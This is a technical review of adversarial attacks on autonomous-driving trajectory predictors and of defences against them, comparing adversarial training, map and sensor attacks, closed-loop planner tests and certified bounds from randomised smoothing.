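Naive training seems to help against the strong attack but do harm against the weaker, constrained one. This is possible even though the constrained attacker can only use paths that were also available to the strong one. For the same model, the constrained attack's worst case can't exceed the strong attack's, but a hardened model can still do worse than an undefended one under the constrained attack.

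Subtracting each model's clean error resolves the paradox. The constrained attack adds 1.48 m to the undefended model's error and 0.96 m to the naively trained model's, so training reduced the added error by 0.52 m. But training also raised clean error by 0.70 m, so total error rose by 0.18 m. Under the strong attack, training reduced the added error by 2.46 m, which outweighed the same 0.70 m increase in clean error, so the total fell by 1.76 m.

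Proportionally, almost all of the robustness carried over to the constrained attack. Naive training removed 37% of the damage from the strong attack and 35% from the constrained one, while RobustTraj removed 86% and 82%. Nobody trained a model on the constrained attack, so the cross-attack gap can't be calculated.

The pattern isn't limited to AgentFormer. In tests of three predictors, each at budgets of 0.5 m and 1 m, naive training gave a higher ADE under the constrained attack than no defence in five of the six cases. In all six, it removed between 34% and 66% of the damage from the attack it was trained on.

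Zhang's combination of augmentation and train-time smoothing may show a real loss of protection. On AgentFormer with a 1 m budget, it removed 33% of the damage from the strong attack but only 11% from the constrained one. Smoothing mainly removes abrupt changes, and the constrained attack has fewer of those, which would explain the drop. On the small AgentFormer, however, it removed 30% of the damage from the strong attack and 36% from the constrained one, so the evidence for this explanation is mixed.

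### Which result counts as a failure

The share of damage removed is the better measure of whether robustness carries over to another attack. By that measure, naive training gave about as much protection under the constrained attack as under the strong one. The rise from 3.34 m to 3.52 m doesn't show that the constrained attack exposed a new weakness, because the extra error was there before the attack began.

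A car's planner, however, has to work with the total error. If the constrained attack were the only realistic threat, the naively trained AgentFormer would be the worse choice with or without an attacker. That is a failure of the defence, but the remedy is to recover clean accuracy rather than to train on a wider range of attacks. RobustTraj's results support this, since it raised the error on clean data by only 0.09 m and lowered the total error under both attacks. With RobustTraj, AgentFormer also avoided all ten collisions that attacks had caused in a test with a planner.

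Low sensitivity is worth little without accuracy, as the MNIST generator shows. A simple calculation can weigh the two. Suppose an attacker is active in a share *q* of the scenes a car meets. Hardening lowers the average error if

$$q\times\text{(reduction under attack)} > (1-q)\times\text{(increase on clean data)}.$$

For naive training and the strong attack, the reduction is 1.76 m and the increase is 0.70 m, so *q* must exceed 28%. For RobustTraj, *q* must exceed only 1.6% with the strong attack and 7.4% with the constrained one. For the AdvDO-trained model under the AdvDO attack, the same calculation with miss rates gives a threshold of 48%.

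Real attacks would surely be much rarer than any of these figures. But average error understates the case for hardening, because one forecast that is wrong by several metres at a critical moment may matter more than many small errors. A developer would need to weight errors by their consequences before deciding whether to harden a predictor. Even so, the calculation shows why the error a defence adds when there is no attack matters so much, and why a defence that adds a lot of it can look worthwhile when tested under a very powerful attack.

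### More realistic attacks

How much damage a realistic attack can do affects that bargain, and published estimates vary widely. Yin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SA-Attack*, found that realism needn't weaken an attack. Their method has two stages:

1. PGD shifts the waypoints by up to 1 m without any limits on dynamics, starting from 20 random perturbations. The result is a reference path, which may be impossible to drive.
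2. A simulated car follows the reference path. It steers towards a point some distance ahead, further away at higher speeds, and can change its curvature only gradually. The car's real next position is the end of the reference path, so that the altered past joins up with the true future.

SA-Attack raised Trajectron++'s ADE on nuScenes from 3.84 m to 7.31 m without a map and from 1.99 m to 5.34 m with one. It also did more damage there than the search attack. Its acceleration never exceeded 1.8 m/s², whereas about 10% of the search attack's paths exceeded 6 m/s², roughly the limit for an ordinary car. Yin and colleagues think that searching directly under tight limits tends to get stuck, and that their unrestricted first stage avoids this.

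Some of the damage may come from how the method samples the final path. It samples at equal intervals, which seems to make the car's speed nearly constant. If a car slowed from 10 m/s to 5 m/s over 2.5 seconds, a constant 7.5 m/s would cover the same distance, but halfway through the car would be 1.6 m behind its true position, and the predictor's input would show no braking. A forecast that then runs too far ahead may be due more to the missing deceleration than to the crafted shape of the path. Comparing the attack with constant-speed versions of unaltered paths would show how much this matters.

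Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion to AdvDO about realism. In their left-turn data, the search attack did about three times as much damage as an attack on the controls (acceleration and curvature), whereas AdvDO found that the attack on the controls did more damage on nuScenes.

The limits may explain much of the difference. The left-turn recordings include several collisions with extreme accelerations, so limits taken from them barely restrained the search attack. Schumann and colleagues restricted their own attack to changes of 2 m/s² in acceleration and 0.05 per metre in curvature. Their waypoints were also 0.1 s apart instead of 0.5 s, which leaves less time for a change in the controls to build up. A developer therefore can't assume either type of attack is the stronger one to train on without testing both on the relevant data.

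To keep the altered path, both past and future, close to the original, they add a penalty for each position,

$$-\ln(d_{\max}-d),$$

where *d* is the distance from the original path and *d*ₘₐₓ is 0.9 m. The penalty grows without limit as *d* approaches 0.9 m. For the future, only sideways distance counts, so the car may run early or late as long as it makes the same turn. With this constraint, the ADE attack's largest shift of the past path fell from 0.84 m to 0.15 m on average, which explains much of its loss of power.

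An attack that alters the future path can also make the car drive into a collision while the forecast barely changes. In the version that changes the controls, 72% of the altered paths led to a collision, but only about 2% of the forecasts showed one. The past path moved by at most 7 cm on average. ADE measured against the original future was 0.12 m, almost the same as without an attack, so an evaluation based on that error would not reveal the danger.

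This version of the attack may have succeeded partly because the car's future was hard or impossible to predict from its past. The future path didn't have to stay close to the original, so the car could behave almost normally until the forecast was made and then swerve. Hardening can't help if the past contains no clue to the swerve. Even when there is a small clue, standard adversarial training could make the forecast worse, because it teaches the model to forecast the original future from a slightly altered past.

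Few studies test defences against these attacks. Yin and colleagues leave defences to future work. In 2026, Schumann and colleagues used their attack on acceleration and curvature to evaluate randomised smoothing, but not adversarial training. They had earlier suggested fine-tuning predictors on the attacked paths. Until someone tries this, the small AdvDO experiment from 2022 remains the best evidence on adversarial training with drivable attacks.

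### Stronger and weaker searches

Papers that change the search method haven't tested adversarially trained predictors either. Li and colleagues (2026) set no limits on dynamics during the search and relied on closeness to the original path to keep the result realistic. They counted an attack on the predicted manoeuvre as successful only if the path also passed a check on vehicle dynamics, and success rates ranged from 41% to 81%. Since their search accepts only paths that push the error past the threshold, most failures were probably paths that a car couldn't drive, so staying close to the original path doesn't reliably keep an attack realistic.

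To compare search methods fairly, they measured the size of their own attack's perturbations, then limited two rival methods to the same range and allowed each 1,000 queries to the model. Their attack did the most damage. Using its own perturbations to set the range may have favoured it, but matching the range and the number of queries is still a good way to isolate the effect of the search method. The same design would work for hardened predictors.

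To isolate the effect of the number of steps, *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* compares the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step, with ten smaller steps of PGD. Its models forecast the self-driving car's own path from 97 numbers that describe the car, its lane and nearby road users, and both attacks could change each number by up to 0.05. Across three models and three intersections, FGSM raised ADE from below 0.08 m to between 1.10 m and 1.52 m, while PGD raised it to between 3.24 m and 3.90 m. A developer who tested only with FGSM would have underestimated the error under PGD by more than half in every case.

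The search method also changed which model had the lower error. At one intersection, a transformer had a lower ADE than a simpler network under FGSM (1.10 m versus 1.13 m) but a higher one under PGD (3.71 m versus 3.24 m). The attacks could alter values that no driver controls, such as the code for a road user's type, so these errors don't measure what a car on the road could cause. One of the models learned through generative adversarial imitation, in which a second network learns to distinguish the model's forecasts from real driving. This isn't adversarial training against attacks, and it gave no consistent protection.

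## Tests with other inputs, less attacker knowledge and a planner in the loop

Adversarial training that alters only one vehicle's path does not train a predictor to be less sensitive to errors in its other inputs, such as the map, the paths of neighbouring vehicles and the direction each vehicle is facing.

Adversarial training against altered paths could make the predictor more sensitive to errors in other inputs, such as the map. Suppose a lateral forecast gives 30% of the weight to the lane centre on the map and 70% to an extrapolation of the past path. Training could reduce the damage from altered paths by reversing these weights. If the map then placed the lane 1 m too far to the left, the forecast would be off by 0.7 m instead of 0.3 m. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens in real predictors.

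### Altered maps

In *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, Zheng, Ying and colleagues (2023) attacked four predictors on nuScenes by altering their maps. They assumed that an attacker can modify the map data a car downloads, and they searched for the small changes that raise ADE and FDE most. Trajectron++ and AgentFormer receive the map as an image, so the attack altered pixels. PGP and LaPred receive it as a set of points along the lanes, so the attack moved those points slightly. The table shows the ADE of the best of ten forecasts.

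| Predictor | Map format | No attack | Attack using gradients | Attack without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | Image | 2.37 m | 4.43 m | 2.71 m |
| AgentFormer | Image | 1.45 m | 2.59 m | 1.70 m |
| PGP | Lane points | 0.94 m | 1.61 m | 1.26 m |
| LaPred | Lane points | 1.22 m | 1.73 m | 1.41 m |

The gradient-based attack raised ADE by 42% to 87%, compared with 14% to 34% for the gradient-free attack. For the two image-based predictors, part of this difference arises because the gradient-free attack could alter only a few patches of the image. For PGP and LaPred, both attacks had the same perturbation limit, so the difference comes from the search.

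LaPred was the least affected, probably because its map encoder begins with a convolutional layer, which combines each lane point with its neighbours. When Zheng and colleagues removed this layer and retrained the model, the attack raised ADE by 108% on a ten-scene subset, compared with 55% for the original. A predictor's design can therefore give some protection without adversarial training.

The team also tried two defences that clean up the map before the predictor uses it. A filter that removes very small features from map images cut AgentFormer's ADE under attack from 3.72 m to 2.23 m, almost the same as without an attack. Smoothing the lane points was less effective, reducing PGP's ADE from 1.35 m to 1.12 m, compared with 0.80 m on the original map. The team doesn't report testing the filter against an attacker who adapts to it, so the first result may be too optimistic.

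None of these predictors was adversarially trained, so the study shows a way attackers could try to fool a hardened predictor but doesn't measure how much protection it would lose.

### Position errors caused through the sensors

An attacker can also distort what the car's sensors measure, without changing the map or any vehicle's real movements. The 2024 attack that used cardboard near a parked car mainly distorted the most recent position and heading. *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the distortion to several consecutive moments, so that the false readings persist as the victim approaches.

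In tests on 50 nuScenes scenes, the attack reached a "collision rate" of 64%, compared with 42% for the earlier attack and zero with no attack. This rate is the share of scenes in which the parked car's forecast path overlaps the victim's planned path, so it counts false alarms, not crashes. The victim's plan shifted by 2.39 m on average, about twice as far as under the earlier attack. Over four consecutive moments, the collision rate averaged 53%, compared with 26% for the earlier attack.

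The advantage was less clear when Yu and colleagues applied the same physical set-up to AgentFormer, a predictor they had not used to design the attack. The collision rate was 26% for the new attack and 28% for the old one, a difference of one scene.

There are two reasons to doubt that training on altered paths would protect against such attacks. The false readings include wrong headings, which an attack on waypoints alone doesn't produce. They also don't have to form a path that a car could drive, so a predictor trained only on drivable attacks, such as those from AdvDO, would have had no similar examples in training. But the main experiments by Yu and colleagues include no adversarially trained predictor, so this too is untested. The 2024 study trained one on the sensor attack itself, so the small benefit it found doesn't show whether training on one attack protects against another.

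### Attacks computed on another model

PGD requires access to the predictor's internals, which a real attacker may not have. If PGD has found the worst case for a hardened predictor, an attacker with less knowledge can't do more damage within the same limits. But PGD may have missed the worst case, as it did with the masked gradients on MNIST and with AgentFormer's random draws. An attack that uses no gradients from the hardened model could then do more damage.

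One such attack is to compute an altered path on a different predictor and hope that it also fools the victim's. In their AdvDO study, Cao and colleagues measured how well this works with a transfer rate:

$$T = \frac{\text{average percentage increase in the victim model's errors}}{\text{average percentage increase in the source model's errors}}.$$

The source model is the one the attacker used to compute the path, and the average covers ADE, FDE, the miss rate and the off-road rate. The transfer rate was at least 77% between versions of the same predictor with and without a map, for both AgentFormer and Trajectron++. Attacks also transferred between the two predictors.

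All four models were undefended, so these rates don't show how well attacks transfer to a hardened predictor. Even a low transfer rate wouldn't prove that a hardened predictor is safe. In the linear forecaster, the attack that shifts the fragile rule's forecast by 61 m moves only the last two waypoints, in opposite directions. The least-squares rule gives these waypoints almost equal weights (0.61 and 0.55), so the two movements nearly cancel and its forecast shifts by only 6 cm. An attack computed on the least-squares rule itself shifts the forecast by 5.98 m. A developer who tested the hardened rule only with attacks made for the undefended one would miss almost all of its remaining weakness.

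### DTP-Attack

DTP-Attack, by Li and colleagues, needs no second model because it uses only the success or failure of each altered path. Before each step towards the original path, it tries a random sideways step that stays roughly the same distance from that path. It shortens its steps when they fail.

The attack has two objectives. One is to suggest a false manoeuvre by pushing the forecast at least 2 m to one side or 3 m forward or back. The other is to raise ADE or FDE above a threshold, which for ADE was 7.5 m on nuScenes and 3.5 m on Apolloscape. The last column below gives the size of the change to the path, which Li and colleagues report as a mean squared error in metres.

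| Predictor | Dataset | False manoeuvres, success | ADE, clean | ADE, attacked | Change to path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | nuScenes | 81% | 4.34 m | 8.27 m | 0.21 |
| GRIP++ | Apolloscape | 76% | 1.66 m | 4.68 m | 0.29 |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 78% | 3.84 m | 8.15 m | 0.12 |
| Trajectron++ | Apolloscape | 80% | 1.00 m | 4.23 m | 0.36 |
| Trajectron++ with map | nuScenes | 41% | 1.99 m | 4.05 m | 0.45 |

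In the first four rows, the attacked ADE is a little above the threshold, as expected from a search that stays close to the boundary of success. These errors therefore depend on the chosen threshold as well as on the predictor. But the version with a map averages 4.05 m, far below 7.5 m, so either the search failed in many scenes or the team used a lower threshold for this model. Attacking it also took the largest change to the path. The map seems to make Trajectron++ considerably harder to attack, at least while the map is correct.

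Li and colleagues didn't test a hardened predictor. The result of such a test would be easy to misread because DTP-Attack has no fixed limit on the size of the shift. Suppose a developer trains a predictor to resist shifts of up to 1 m. If the smallest successful attack needs a shift of 1.5 m, the defence has worked as intended even though the attack succeeded. But if a shift of 0.5 m is enough, and PGD with a 1 m limit had found no comparable attack, then PGD was too weak and the predictor was less robust than it appeared.

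Randomness could also make a predictor look robust when it isn't. If the predictor makes new random draws for each forecast, the same path may succeed once and fail the next time, which could disrupt the attack's search.

Even a "black-box" attacker would need a copy of the predictor or some other way to query it at leisure, so the term doesn't mean that the attack could be carried out from a passing car. Li and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per scene, and deciding whether an attempt has succeeded requires comparing the forecast with the path the vehicle actually drove.

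### Collisions when the car replans

A closed-loop test shows what the car would do with a wrong forecast. The simulated car carries out its plan, observes the result and replans as the scene changes. It may recover from a bad forecast half a second later, or the forecast may put it in a position from which it can't recover.

In the AdvDO study, Cao and colleagues connected attacked predictors to two planners. One is rule-based and keeps the car in the middle of its lane. The other uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly calculates the best controls for the next few seconds. The table shows in how many of 150 scenes the car collided or left the road.

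| Outcome | One six-second plan | Replanning every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, rule-based planner | 26 | 12 |
| Collisions, MPC planner | 10 | 7 |
| Off the road, MPC planner | 43 | 23 |

The rule-based planner can't leave the road, but it had more collisions because, according to Cao and colleagues, it also can't dodge an oncoming car. How dangerous a predictor is can therefore depend on the planner that uses it.

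Replanning roughly halved two of the three counts, but not all of that drop is due to replanning, because the attack also changed. With a single plan, the attack had to distort one forecast, but with replanning it had to distort six in a row using one continuous path. The team tested no hardened predictors. It also doesn't give counts for the same scenes without an attack, so some of the collisions might have happened anyway.

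The RobustTraj study does include a hardened predictor. Cao and colleagues attacked AgentFormer over a sequence of forecasts, with perturbations limited to 1 m, while an MPC planner drove the car. Because the model's forecasts depend on random draws, the attack averaged its gradients over many of them. The undefended AgentFormer led to ten collisions and the hardened one to none. In one scene the study shows in detail, a predictor defended with augmentation and smoothing still caused a collision.

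The fall from ten collisions to zero is unlikely to be chance. If hardening made no difference, all ten changes would go in the same direction only about one time in a thousand. But the team doesn't state how many scenes it used, so readers can't calculate a collision rate. If it had used 150 scenes, as in the AdvDO study, zero collisions would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

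This result also shows why displacement error is an incomplete guide. Under a 1 m attack on single forecasts, the hardened AgentFormer's ADE was still a metre higher than the undefended model's on clean data, but the remaining errors were apparently not the kind that made this planner crash. However, the test used the same type of attack as the training, and nobody repeated it with drivable attacks, altered maps or false sensor readings, so it doesn't measure the gap between seen and unseen attacks.

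Closed-loop tests could also detect dangers that displacement error misses. For example, an attack by Schumann and colleagues hides a coming collision from the predictor only 1.2 seconds before the possible impact. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 12 m in that time. Whether it could still stop depends on how quickly the planner detects the error, and only a test with a planner can measure that.

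### What replayed traffic leaves out

In the AdvDO tests, all other vehicles follow their recorded paths regardless of what the car does. In one of the collisions that Cao and colleagues show, a false forecast makes the car stop and the vehicle behind drives into it. A real driver might have braked in time, so replayed traffic can exaggerate the consequences of an attack.

Replayed traffic can also make driving look easier than it is. *nuPlan*, a simulator based on recorded traffic, scores planners from 0 to 100 on progress, safety margins, speed and comfort. *CaRL* (2025) reports that Diffusion Planner scored 90 with replayed traffic but 83 when other vehicles reacted to it by a simple rule. Planners that learn by imitating recordings seem to struggle when traffic no longer behaves as recorded. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the simple rule with learned behaviour closer to human driving, which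 revealed differences between planners more clearly in complex scenes.

It is therefore hard to predict whether reactive traffic would raise or lower the collision counts from 2022. Reactive traffic could also change how much hardening appears to help, if the undefended predictor's main fault is that it causes unnecessary braking and the drivers behind can usually compensate.

### Newer closed-loop tests

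The closest recent evidence comes from end-to-end planners, which go from camera images to the car's own path without a separate trajectory predictor. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, trained two of them, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, on computed dangerous scenes:

1. They copied the part of the planner that chooses the path and trained a small adapter to supply it with vehicle positions instead of images. This made gradients cheap to compute.
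2. They adjusted another vehicle's acceleration and steering to bring it into the planned path.
3. They calculated a safe escape for each scene and rejected the scenes that had none, about 15%.
4. They turned 50 scenes per planner into realistic video and fine-tuned the planner to follow the escapes.

This differs from adversarial training of a predictor, which teaches the predictor to give the original answer despite a misleading input. Here the danger is real, and the planner has to learn a new response.

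The closed-loop test used a separate benchmark, NeuroNCAP, with stationary, oncoming and crossing vehicles. The table shows collision rates, averaged over three training runs for the fine-tuned planners.

| Fine-tuned on scenes computed against | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| SparseDrive | 12.2% | 30.8% |
| DiffusionDrive | 15.7% | 19.2% |

Training on computed scenes thus helped in test scenes from another source, but how much depended on the planner used to compute them. SparseDrive kept 12.3 of its 15.8 points of improvement when it trained on scenes made for DiffusionDrive, but DiffusionDrive kept only 6.7 of its 18.3 points when it trained on scenes made for SparseDrive. Seyam and colleagues found that the attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly vehicles cutting in, while those on SparseDrive were more varied. A developer who hardens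 one model with attacks computed on another may therefore lose much of the benefit.

The study also shows that a planner's displacement error can fall without reducing its collision rate. The team fine-tuned DiffusionDrive on scenes in which another vehicle passes close by, using as the label the recorded path, which doesn't react to that vehicle. In a test that also scored plans against recorded paths, its displacement error fell from 2.37 to 1.22, the best result of any method. In the closed-loop test, its collision rate was 38.8%, no better than before fine-tuning.

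Two other studies come close to what is missing. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) fine-tunes planners against learned adversarial traffic. One of its tests keeps the scenarios the same and changes only the traffic, from normal to adversarial, with at most two hostile vehicles at a time. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains a model to predict the self-driving car's own path while simulated traffic reacts to it. This reduced collision rates by up to 27.0% on nuScenes compared with training on recordings, but the study involved no attacks.

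No one appears to have published a closed-loop test of an adversarially trained, stand-alone trajectory predictor since RobustTraj, or ever published one done on a road. For the 2024 cardboard attack, researchers drove a real car past a parked one and recorded laser scans, then ran the driving software on the recordings with an undefended predictor. The attack shifted the planned path by more than 1 m in 18 of 20 runs, but because the software ran on recordings, the car never acted on the false forecasts.

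## Certified bounds: what randomised smoothing covers and what it leaves out

Testing a predictor with attacks can miss its worst case, but randomised smoothing can limit the damage even from attacks nobody has tried. It makes many copies of the observed path, adds random noise to each, runs the predictor on them and combines the forecasts. Plain trajectory smoothing averages neighbouring waypoints and doesn't guarantee any limit on the damage.

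### From noise to a bound

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, developed a version called median smoothing for models that draw boxes around objects in images. To apply it to trajectories, let *f* be one coordinate of the forecast, *x* the observed path and ε normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every input coordinate. Write *q*ₚ(*x*) for the value that a share *p* of the noisy forecasts *f*(*x* + ε) fall below. The smoothed forecast is the median, *q*₀.₅(*x*). For every perturbation δ with an L2 norm of at most *R*,

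$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\; q_{0.5}(x+\delta)\;\le\; q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(x),$$

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The argument has three steps:

1. Pick a threshold, and let *p* be the share of noisy copies of *x* whose forecast falls below it. An attack moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ without changing its shape.
2. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so *p* can't change much. A result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, gives the exact limit: the new share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *R*/σ) and at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) + *R*/σ).
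3. Choose the threshold so that *p* = Φ(*R*/σ). After the attack, at least Φ(0), or half, of the forecasts still fall below it, so the median does too. The lower limit follows in the same way.

With *R* = 0.1 m and σ = 0.2 m, for example, the attacked forecast must stay between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original noisy forecasts. A car has only the path it receives, which an attacker may already have altered, but the bound works in both directions. The original path lies within *R* of the altered one, so the range computed from the altered path contains the smoothed forecast for the original.

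Averaging the noisy forecasts instead of taking their median also gives a bound, but only if the output has known limits *l* and *u*. If *g*(*x*) is the average, the attacked average lies between

$$l+(u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(\tfrac{g(x)-l}{u-l}\Big)\pm\frac{R}{\sigma}\right).$$

Suppose a coordinate can range from −50 m to 50 m and its average over the noisy forecasts is zero. With *R* at half of σ, the bound on the average is ±19 m, however closely the forecasts agree. If the forecasts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m, the bound on the median is only ±0.5 m.

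In practice, the percentiles come from a finite number of noisy copies, so Chiang and colleagues widen the range until it holds with a chosen confidence. With 100 copies and 99.9% confidence, the upper limit in the example would be roughly the 84th-lowest forecast instead of the 69th.

### One bound for every target and search method

Repeating the calculation for both coordinates of each future waypoint gives a box around every predicted position. If the altered path is within the radius, the forecast stays inside the boxes, regardless of the attacker's goal (a high ADE or a false lane change) or search method (PGD or a particle swarm). Adversarial training on lateral attacks gives no such bound for longitudinal ones.

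The boxes also bound each kind of error. If the true future is known, the ADE is at most the average distance from each true waypoint to the farthest corner of its box. The worst rightward error depends on the corner farthest to the right. These bounds may be loose, because an attack usually can't push every coordinate to its limit at once.

A valid bound may also be too wide to be useful. Smoothing leaves a linear rule unchanged because the noise averages out, so the bound for the fragile two-waypoint forecaster would be 43.1 m per metre of radius.

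### What the radius covers

An L2 radius limits the total change to a path, whereas most trajectory attacks limit the change to each waypoint or coordinate. Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, give the general conversion. For an input of *d* numbers, an L2 guarantee of radius *R* covers every perturbation whose L*ρ* norm, for any *ρ* of 2 or more, is at most

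$$d^{\,1/\rho-1/2}\,R .$$

For the L∞ norm this is *R*/√*d*. The table shows what it means for paths with two coordinates per waypoint.

| Observed path | L2 radius | Guaranteed when every coordinate can change |
|---|---|---|
| 9 waypoints | 0.1 m | 0.024 m |
| 20 waypoints | 0.5 m | 0.079 m |
| 20 waypoints | 1.26 m | 0.2 m |
| 20 waypoints | 6.32 m | 1 m |

If the usual 1 m limit applies to the distance each waypoint moves rather than to each coordinate, the required radius for 20 waypoints is about 4.5 m. An attacker with an L1 budget is easier to cover, because a change whose absolute values sum to 0.5 m has an L2 norm of at most 0.5 m.

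Covering a larger radius requires more noise. To keep the bound between the 31st and 69th percentiles at a radius of 1.26 m, σ must be about 2.5 m. A car moving at 10 m/s travels only 1 m between waypoints recorded 0.1 s apart, so this much noise would scramble their order.

The guarantee does not cover changes to the path that exceed the radius, or changes to any input without added noise, such as the map. Within the radius, it covers even jagged paths that no car could drive, so the bound may be wider than necessary for an attacker who has to drive the altered path.

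### Certified results for pedestrians

*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad et al., 2024) introduced certification by smoothing to trajectory prediction. Its experiments used Trajnet++, a benchmark that combines three datasets of pedestrians in crowds, with nine observed waypoints and forecasts 4.8 seconds ahead. The radius was 0.1 m and σ ranged from 0.08 m to 0.4 m. Before each forecast, a small diffusion model removed some of the added noise.

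The table compares final displacement errors (FDE). The guaranteed worst FDE is the distance from the true endpoint to the farthest point of the box. A collision means the forecast path hits a neighbour's true path. A possible collision means a neighbour enters one of the boxes.

| Predictor | FDE, original | FDE, smoothed | Guaranteed worst FDE | Collisions, smoothed | Possible collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
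| Social-Force | 1.25 m | 1.26 m | 2.27 m | 8.0% | 46% |
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 10.6% | 57% |

Smoothing reduces accuracy on clean data only slightly, but its guarantee covers only small changes to the input. If every coordinate moves, each can move by only 2.4 cm. EqMotion is the most accurate predictor on clean data, while D-Pool has the lowest guaranteed bound on worst-case error.

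For EqMotion with an FDE of 1.13 m, the distance from the centre of the final box to a corner is 0.99 m, about ten times the permitted change to the input. It grows to 1.21 m if the attacker can also alter the neighbours' paths. At an FDE of 1.2 m, the diffusion model reduces this distance from 1.20 m to 0.78 m. Median smoothing also gives much smaller boxes than averaging.

More noise shrinks the boxes further but makes the forecasts less accurate. This is partly because heavy noise obscures the observed path, so the smoothed predictor depends less on it. Cao and colleagues saw something similar when adversarial training made their digit generator's output independent of its input.

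The team used 100 noisy copies per forecast and gave no confidence level for the percentiles, so the boxes are better treated as estimates than as strict guarantees. In the supplement to the conference version, *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), they compared the bound with a real attack. On a subset of the data, PGD with an L2 limit of 0.1 m raised the unsmoothed EqMotion's FDE from 1.12 m to 1.73 m. The smoothed version's certified worst-case FDE was 1.87 m. This bound is close to the error the attack caused in the original model, but because it is higher, it doesn't show that smoothing made the model more robust.

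### TrajRS: certifying that a forecast is safe

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, certify a yes-or-no property instead of a box. They call a forecast safe if its ADE is below a threshold *s*, and define two kinds of robustness:

- A model is robust for the optimal prediction if the best of its *k* forecasts stays safe under every permitted change.
- It is robust for all possible predictions if every forecast it could produce stays safe.

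The second definition is much harder to meet for models that deliberately suggest several different futures. In both cases, the smoothed model takes a vote among the noisy copies and outputs "safe" if at least half of them pass. If a share *p* of them pass, the vote can't change within the radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

In practice, *p* is a lower confidence limit calculated from the samples, so the radius has a maximum even if every sample passes. With 1,000 samples and the team's confidence level, that maximum is about 2.4σ.

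For the second definition, the team reports results for one pedestrian from the ETH/UCY datasets, with σ = 0.3 m. The table shows the certified radius at each threshold.

| Predictor | *s* = 2 m | *s* = 3 m | *s* = 4 m | *s* = 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m |
| MID | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 m | 0.48 m | 0.70 m |
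| MemoNet | none | 0.17 m | 0.38 m | 0.56 m |

The repeated 0.73 m is the ceiling, so it probably understates how much noise Trajectron++ and MID could tolerate. But the thresholds are loose. The forecasts run for 4.8 seconds in steps of 0.4 seconds, so predicting that someone walking at 1.3 m/s will stand still gives an ADE of about 3.4 m, which would count as safe under a 4 m threshold.

The radii may also seem to cover larger changes than they do. Under the definitions, an attacker can change each person's path by up to the radius, but the theorem limits the total change to everyone's paths. With three neighbours, a radius of 0.73 m covers a change of about 0.37 m to each of the four paths.

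The test of the best-of-20 definition used 500 samples, 10,000 noisy copies of each, and a 2 m threshold for ETH/UCY. The share of samples certified as safe fell gradually as the radius grew, then dropped sharply at the ceiling. Until then, it stayed above the share that the unsmoothed models got right under PGD.

Smoothing's effect on clean error varied between models. At σ = 1 m, Trajectron++'s best-of-20 ADE improved from 0.29 m to 0.26 m, while MemoNet's rose from 0.21 m to 0.59 m. Zhang, Jin and colleagues attribute the improvements to grouping forecasts into 20 clusters and keeping a typical one from each, which filters out stray forecasts. Noise could also lower this error by spreading the 20 candidates more widely, since the score counts only the one closest to the truth. The wider spread wouldn't make the forecasts more useful to a planner that has no way to identify the best candidate.

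### Measured robustness for vehicles

Evidence for vehicles is mostly empirical. Schumann and colleagues (2026) attacked smoothed predictors and measured the errors, but did not compute certified bounds. They used left-turn simulator data (L-GAP) and German roundabout recordings (rounD), with 20 noisy copies per forecast.

One study compared adding noise to positions with adding it to the vehicle's controls, acceleration and curvature. Position noise makes a path erratic, while control noise leaves it drivable. The study scaled the control noise to produce roughly the same spread in position as the position noise, so a σ of 0.25 m corresponds to random accelerations of about 1.4 m/s².

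For each predictor, one smoothing setting reduced the error under all the attacks on both datasets without retraining. The table shows ADE without and with smoothing at σ = 0.25 m.

| Predictor | Noise on | Dataset | No attack | 0.25 m attack | 1 m attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | Positions | L-GAP | 0.47 → 0.47 m | 0.66 → 0.64 m | 2.06 → 2.02 m |
| Trajectron++ | Positions | rounD | 0.12 → 0.34 m | 4.99 → 1.41 m | 6.34 → 2.71 m |
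| ADAPT | Controls | L-GAP | 1.17 → 1.16 m | 1.87 → 1.51 m | 2.95 → 1.43 m |
| ADAPT | Controls | rounD | 0.54 → 0.49 m | 0.66 → 0.54 m | 0.75 → 0.57 m |

The benefit of smoothing ranges from almost nothing to a reduction of more than 70%. On clean data, smoothing slightly improved ADAPT but nearly tripled Trajectron++'s error on rounD. Training Trajectron++ on noisy paths as well brought that error down only to 0.30 m at best, but it did improve robustness. With control noise of 0.25 m in both training and testing, its ADE under the 1 m attack was 1.10 m.

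A poor choice of noise can make a predictor less robust. When the team added control noise of 1 m to Trajectron++ on rounD only during testing, its ADE under attack rose to more than 10 m. The team also picked the two best settings using the same data it used to measure the benefit, so the improvements may be somewhat smaller on new data.

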